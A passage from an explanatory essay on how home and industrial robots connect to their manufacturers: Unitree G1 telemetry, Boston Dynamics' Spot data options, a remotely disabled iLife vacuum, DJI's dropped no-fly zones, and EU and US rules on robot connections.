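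Much of this is compatible with the recording. Battery readings and joint temperatures reasonably count as health status, and a robot already on Wi-Fi will naturally make connections as soon as it starts. The two sides disagree mainly about what the owner has agreed to. Unitree treats connecting the robot as authorisation, but Mayoral-Vilches found no privacy policy, no request for consent and no setting to stop the reports. Someone who connects a robot to the home network to download updates probably doesn't realise that it will also report its joint positions 288 times a day.

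Mayoral-Vilches and Unitree also disagree about where the data goes. Mayoral-Vilches says the servers are in China, where the authorities could demand the data. The robot's settings list one address for China and another for everywhere else, which fits Unitree's account better, although the addresses don't prove where the servers are.

CIIRC warns that even motion data, collected for long enough, can reveal a building's layout and people's routines. That is a fair concern about a continuous record of a robot's location. A posture report every five minutes would show when a household uses the robot, but very little about the floor plan.

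CIIRC also notes that the public evidence rests mainly on the two Alias papers and that nobody has repeated the work at scale across versions of the robot's software. Alias sells robot security, so it benefits if customers are worried. But it published its measurements, so readers can see where its summary goes too far.

Owners can't easily stop the reports. According to Mayoral-Vilches, the robot restarts the reporting program whenever someone ends it, and encrypts the settings that contain the server's address. He recommends blocking the connection on the home or office network, or keeping the robot offline, which disables some of its functions. CIIRC adds that Unitree's warranty doesn't cover a robot whose owner has modified it without permission.

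### What Spot's customers can refuse

Boston Dynamics gives its customers more choice. Its *Spot Privacy Notice*, last updated in January 2026, divides the robot's data into service logs and performance metrics.

Spot's service logs contain raw sensor data and may include images and sound. Boston Dynamics receives them only if the customer has agreed to automatic transfers or sends a log by hand, usually to get a fault repaired. A customer can also turn off image logging for later logs. Boston Dynamics deletes the logs six months after receiving them unless it still needs them.

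Performance metrics record how far Spot has walked, how often it has fallen or hit something, and general facts about its maps, such as the number of waypoints. They exclude images, sound and detailed scans. Spot sends the metrics automatically whenever it goes online. Customers can turn this off on the Enterprise version but not on the Explorer version.

A customer can withhold the most revealing data from Boston Dynamics and still use the robot, which doesn't need an internet connection to work. But the company encrypts the service logs so that only its staff can read them, which means a customer who agrees to send one can't see what is in it. All customers can read the performance metrics, though some can't refuse to send them.

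The notice is the company's own description, while the evidence about the G1 comes from someone who intercepted its messages. The comparison therefore shows that a manufacturer can design a robot with these choices, but not that Spot's traffic would pass the same test. Spot's customers also have much more influence than a family choosing a household robot, because Spot is an expensive industrial machine and its customers often have security departments that ask about this before buying.

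Manufacturers collect telemetry for good reasons, to diagnose faults and improve their products, but none of this data is for approving Spot's plans. A server-side check doesn't require it, so a manufacturer could make the check mandatory and let the owner decide whether to share the telemetry.

### The vacuum that stopped working

The case for server control depends on manufacturers using their power over robots to keep people safe. A dispute over a $300 vacuum is often cited as a counterexample. Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum* reports that an engineer named Harishankar noticed his iLife A11 was constantly sending logs and telemetry to its manufacturer. He hadn't agreed to this, so he blocked the telemetry servers on his home network but left the update servers reachable.

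The vacuum kept working for a while and then wouldn't turn on. Technicians at the service centre found nothing wrong with it. Back at home, it worked for a few days and failed again. This happened several times before the service centre refused to take it, saying the warranty had run out.

Harishankar took the vacuum apart and found a command in its logs, timestamped at the moment the vacuum had stopped working. He reversed the command and restarted the vacuum, and it ran. He later got it working entirely offline using some hardware and software of his own.

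Harishankar concluded that someone or something had shut the vacuum down remotely. The log is decent evidence that a command stopped it, because the times matched and undoing the command got the vacuum working again. It is much weaker evidence of who issued the command or why. An employee could have sent it, or an automatic system on the server could have disabled any vacuum that stopped reporting. The vacuum's own software might also have issued the command after failing to reach the telemetry server, in which case nobody outside the house was involved. Harishankar was unsure whether it was "intentional punishment or automated enforcement".

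The repairs don't settle the question either. Tom's Hardware says the vacuum worked at the service centre because the network there was open, but the technicians also reset its software, which could also explain why it worked. Harishankar could have tested this by unblocking the telemetry servers at home and seeing whether the vacuum kept running. The article relies on Harishankar's account and includes no comment from iLife.

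Nothing in the story suggests that safety was the reason. The vacuum hadn't hurt anyone, and if iLife did want to stop a machine that it could no longer monitor, it didn't tell the owner or, apparently, the technicians. Not telling them is a serious fault whatever the cause. A manufacturer that stops a robot for safety should tell the owner, who will otherwise treat the stop as a breakdown and try to repair it. Harishankar did this and ended up with a vacuum that iLife could no longer reach.

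### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI, which makes the Romo vacuum but is much better known for drones, gave up a drone safeguard that it had run for about a decade. Its drones compared their satellite position with a map of restricted areas. Near a major airport, for example, a drone would not take off, or would stop at the edge of the zone. A pilot with permission to fly there could ask DJI to unlock the area. The drone and its controller enforced the restriction, while DJI controlled the map and many of the exceptions.

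In January 2025, DJI announced it would stop blocking flights in its no-fly areas in the United States. Its apps would show the Federal Aviation Administration's official zones, and those areas would become "Enhanced Warning Zones". A pilot who enters one gets an alert but can dismiss it and keep flying. DJI delivered the change through updates, so it applied to drones people already owned.

DJI argued that the pilot, not the manufacturer, should be responsible for obeying the law. The aviation authority had never required the restrictions, and it could now identify offenders because most drones must broadcast their identity and position. DJI also said that waiting for an unlock had delayed legitimate flights, including those of emergency services, and that there was no evidence that a similar change in Europe a year earlier had increased risk.

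Brendan Schulman, who had previously run DJI's policy department, disagreed. He said there was substantial evidence that automatic restrictions had made aviation safer, and he was particularly worried about pilots who don't know the rules. This is a strong objection, because careless pilots are the ones an automatic limit helps. Broadcasting a drone's identity makes it easier to find such a pilot afterwards, but it doesn't keep the drone away from aircraft.

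The announcement came days after a consumer drone hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles, and many people found the timing alarming. The collision happened under the old system, so it is evidence that the restrictions had gaps, not that removing them caused harm. Later counts of drone sightings near airports can't show whether removing them caused harm, because the counts depend on what pilots and others happen to notice and report. They also usually don't include the make of drone or whether its software would once have stopped it.

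Household robots will produce the same conflict. A plan check will sometimes stop a nurse or carer from doing something necessary, customers will complain, and the manufacturer will be able to turn the check into a warning for everyone with one update. That may sometimes be the right decision. But the people most at risk from DJI's change were aircraft passengers, who had no part in the decision, and a visitor or neighbour would be in the same position with a robot. No US rule required the no-fly zones, so DJI was free to withdraw them.

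### What EU law requires of the connection

Four EU laws are relevant to a robot's connection to its manufacturer. They cover physical safety, security and data, and not all of them fully apply yet.

The Machinery Regulation of 2023 replaces the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. It requires manufacturers to design control systems that withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a hazard. Connecting another device to the machine, including a remote one, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must also keep evidence of any intervention in its safety software and be able to show which version it is running. An owner could use this information to find out whether an update had changed a safety check.

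Under the regulation, a failed or faulty wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. This rule suits a humanoid better than the old directive's automatic stop, which could make it fall.

For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation also limits a remote supervisor to starting the machine, stopping it, or moving it to a safe position, and only while the supervisor can see the area around it, directly or through cameras. These limits would allow a remote stop command, but somebody may have to look into the home before sending the command, which would reduce privacy.

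However, the regulation may not apply to every household robot. It excludes household appliances, such as robot vacuums, that other EU laws on electrical or radio equipment already cover. It is less clear whether a humanoid sold for housework counts as a household appliance.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers almost any product that connects to a network. It also covers the manufacturer's remote processing if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, so a server-side plan check would normally have to meet the same standards as the robot. Most of the Act's requirements apply from December 11, 2027. Products will have to be secure by default, block unauthorised access, and collect only the data they need for their purpose. Manufacturers will have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Security updates will install automatically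 by default where appropriate, but owners must have an easy way to opt out.

The act doesn't ban remote access. A documented connection with separate credentials for each robot could comply, but an undisclosed tunnel that opens with a single shared key, like the one in the Unitree Go1, would be very hard to defend.

Since September 11, 2026, the act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product, and to report severe security incidents. The reporting duty would not have covered most robot flaws disclosed so far, because researchers found them and there was no evidence that criminals had used them. SharkNinja could have taken the same four months to repair its servers without breaking the 24-hour rule. The duty to fix known flaws without delay takes effect with the rest of the act in 2027.

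The Data Act has applied since September 12, 2025. Before a sale, the seller must tell the buyer what kinds of data a connected product generates, how much, and whether it stores the data on the device or on a server. The owner can get the data free of charge on request, and the manufacturer may use non-personal data only under a contract with the owner. Products placed on the market after September 12, 2026 must make the data directly accessible to the owner where relevant and technically feasible.

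The act could make it difficult in Europe to justify a log that only the manufacturer can read, like Spot's service logs, although the act also lets companies protect trade secrets. The act gives owners limited power over the connection, because a manufacturer can write its uses of the data into the sales contract, and most people will accept that contract when they buy the robot.

Personal data has stronger protection under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Mayoral-Vilches argues that the G1's reports break the regulation's rules on lawful processing and on informing people. This is a security researcher's reading of the law, not a regulator's finding. The argument is more persuasive about the missing privacy information than about battery temperatures, which reveal little about anyone.

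None of these laws requires a manufacturer to keep its servers running for as long as people own the robots. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that is closing down and can no longer meet its obligations will have to notify the authorities and, as far as it can, its customers. Moxie's owners also got a warning, but they needed a replacement server.

### US restrictions on foreign robots

The United States has focused on where robots are made. On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of products that it considers a threat to national security. These are mobile robots such as humanoids and robot dogs. Most electronic devices need the commission's authorisation before anyone can import or sell them, and products on the list can't get it.

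The FCC added foreign-produced advanced robotic devices to its Covered List largely because of risks from their network connections. Its notice (2026) quotes a finding by national security agencies that hostile actors could use the robots' data to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the agencies cited incidents in which outsiders had accessed the cameras and maps of home robots.

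The restriction depends on where a robot is made, not on how it connects. It applies to robots made abroad, including those of American companies, unless the Department of War approves a particular device or class of devices. A new foreign-made humanoid therefore needs an exemption even if it sends nothing to its manufacturer. The restriction doesn't cover American-made humanoids, including any that send the manufacturer video from every room. The notice identifies the restricted robots by place of production and not by company, although Humanoid Guide reported that the commission had listed Unitree.

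The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure makes this objection to a related Senate bill, the American Security Robotics Act, introduced in March 2026. The bill would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots made by companies under the control of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. The Alliance argues that the danger depends on where a robot's data goes, and that an American-built robot could still run a foreign model or send its data to a foreign server. It adds that US authorities also have legal powers to demand data from American cloud companies.

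The argument is right about privacy and security flaws, which have also appeared in American companies' products, such as Shark's vacuums. It is less convincing about governments. A government can pressure a manufacturer within its borders to misuse an update system, and inspecting current data traffic would not rule that out. A manufacturer's country of origin is therefore worth considering, but it is a poor substitute for examining the connection.

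China's foreign ministry accused the US government of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies, SecurityWeek reported. The commercial stakes are large. Unitree and its Chinese competitor AgiBot each shipped more than 5,000 of the roughly 15,000 humanoids sold worldwide in 2025, while Tesla and Figure each shipped at most a few hundred.

Congress has considered narrower measures. The GUARD Act, which Moolenaar and two other House members introduced in June 2026, would have security agencies review humanoids and robot dogs from adversary countries for the same list, according to Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026). Within two months, the commission had gone further with its broader listing. In July, the House passed a bill to bar the military from using Chinese robots, as Chen (2026) reported in *US eyes ban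 on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*. The commission's listing doesn't address military use, since it doesn't affect what the federal government buys.

The FCC restrictions don't affect robots that people already own either. According to an FCC fact sheet, shops can also keep selling models that the agency authorised earlier. Unitree told investors that its main existing products were still authorised but that it might be unable to sell future models in the United States (Ma, 2026, *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*). The G1, with the telemetry and flaws that researchers have described, can therefore stay on sale, while a better-protected successor might not be allowed in.

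According to Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices* (2026), the listing would have blocked security patches for already authorised robots if the FCC hadn't issued a waiver the same day. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* explains that the waiver allows software updates, including security fixes, until at least January 1, 2029. If the FCC lets the waiver lapse, Americans could have foreign robots that still connect to their makers' servers but can no longer receive updates from them.
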